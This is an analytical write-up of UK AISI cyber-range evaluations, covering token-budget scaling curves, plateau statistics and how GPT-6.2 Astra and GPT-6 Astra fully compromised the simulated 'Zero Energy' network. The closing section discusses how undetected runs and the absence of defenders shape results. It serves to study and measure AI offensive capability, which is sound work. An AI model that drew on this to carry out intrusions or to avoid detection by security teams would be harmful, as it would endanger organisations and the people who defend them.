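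For four of the models, the average comes from fewer runs after 10 million tokens, which can distort the curve at that point. Suppose 15 runs average 8 steps at 10 million tokens, but the five that continue already average 10. The curve then jumps by two steps without the agent using any more tokens.

A log-linear curve also has a different meaning when testers count steps in a single attack. Once compaction has stopped the history from growing, an agent working at a steady pace might complete one step for every 3 million tokens. It would complete 3 steps by 10 million tokens and all 32 by 96 million, so its curve would bend sharply upward on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on that axis means that each step takes more tokens than the one before. If a tenfold increase in budget adds six steps, each further step multiplies the total tokens used by

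$$10^{1/6} \approx 1.47.$$

The slope of the curve depends partly on how the designers divided the attack into steps. If they split one late step into three, the curve would rise more steeply there, even though the agent would have done the same work.

According to AISI, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 12 times the standard budget for AISI's CTF challenges, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. The best models' two-hour time horizon at the standard budget implies a similar rate of 1.25 million tokens per hour. But 30 million is the smallest budget at which any model succeeded, so a typical successful run may need far more.

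Longer runs don't have to be expensive, but the cheapest models may make little progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which AISI doesn't consider a leading cybersecurity model even for when it was released.

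### Which models were still improving

McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau rule to five of the models on The Last Ones. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

The rule is lax for CTFs, but a plateau on The Last Ones is strong evidence that progress had stopped. With five runs of 32 steps each, one more completed step raises the score by 0.625 percentage points. If that step comes between 50 million and 100 million tokens, the slope at the cap is

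$$\frac{0.625}{0.301} \approx 2.1$$

points per tenfold increase, which is above the threshold of 1. Even with ten runs, the slope would be just over 1. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview therefore can't have completed a single new step in the second half of their budgets. For the other three models, one extra step in one run would have been enough to count as still improving.

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of the model, which AISI found could finish The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A finished run can't add more steps, so a better model can have a flatter curve at the end. The newer version's unfinished runs had also stalled, but they probably got stuck on a range the model was able to finish, since its other attempts succeeded.

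The rise from 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both versions had the same chance of finishing, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had allowed the earlier version up to 100 million tokens on that range as well, so these gains probably come from the model rather than a larger budget.

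Sonnet 4.5's low plateau is harder to explain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it had reached the limit of its ability, but AISI warns that such curves can't show whether an agent lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The open model GLM-5.2, for example, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled for reasons the curve doesn't show.

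### Zero Energy

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern security controls. Zero Energy has no planted route, unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted a series of weaknesses for the agent to find. The agent has to find its own way to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

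AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. In December 2026, it announced that two models had done so the first time it used the range:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
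| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. If AISI had capped runs at that number, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

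Judging by cost, GPT-6 Astra appears to have needed even more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median works out to about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, GPT-6 Astra's $429 would buy about 187 million tokens, so the 100 million cap used on The Last Ones would have ended more than half of its successful runs early. This estimate is rough because the two models may differ in price or in how much of their input the provider caches.

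### Why GPT-5.6 Sol failed

Sol may have failed because it lacked the ability or because its runs were too short. AISI acknowledges that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, as Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports.

Sol might have needed a larger token budget than the newer models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on other hacking tasks cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. If Sol is also less efficient on Zero Energy, it might need well over the 187 million tokens estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

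Other evidence points to a gap in ability. Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, so it can sustain a long attack when it has a planted route to follow. On Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen an agent do in its ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already found that Sol had clear limitations against well-protected targets and performed worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period. A larger budget would give Sol more time to find a route, but it could also lose track of a longer run.

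Lack of ability is therefore probably at least part of the explanation, but a larger budget might still have produced some successes. Help Net Security doesn't report Sol's token budget or how many tokens its runs used. Bad luck is also possible, since 12 attempts with a 10% chance of success each would all fail 28% of the time.

Step-based scoring would help here, but it is harder without a planted route, because agents may take different paths and the designers can't list the steps in advance. AISI could instead record a few milestones that any successful attack must pass and run Sol with several times its original budget. If Sol reached more milestones in the longer runs, its original budget was too small. If it stopped at the same point every time, extra tokens alone would be unlikely to help.

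### The limits of the simulations

A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details and no internet access. They therefore skipped part of the planned attack, and the median of 73.1 million tokens probably understates what the full range would require. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

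The simulated network is also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the outdated systems that many companies still run. AISI turned off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

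AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance, so this is a reasonable description of their abilities. But the setup error and the lack of defenders made the attack easier, so the results are less convincing as a floor for how the models would do against a real company.

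The lack of defenders has the largest effect on how much a large token budget helps. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and The Last Ones had no defenders at all and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose a security team had a 1% chance of catching the agent for every million tokens it used. The agent would have about a 90% chance of using 10 million tokens undetected, but only a 48% chance of using 73 million. Its performance would then level off at a smaller budget than in an undefended network, even if the agent were just as capable. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders, and AISI plans ranges with live monitoring and incident response.
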